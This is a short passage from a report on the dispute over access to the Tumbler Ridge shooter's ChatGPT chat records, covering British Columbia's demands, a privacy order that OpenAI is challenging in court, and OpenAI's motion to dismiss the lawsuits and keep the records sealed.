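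Reading the records later requires access to them, which is now in dispute in the Tumbler Ridge case. The chats could show whether OpenAI's reviewers misread what they saw in June 2025 or read it correctly and applied a bad rule. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In November, the company asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).
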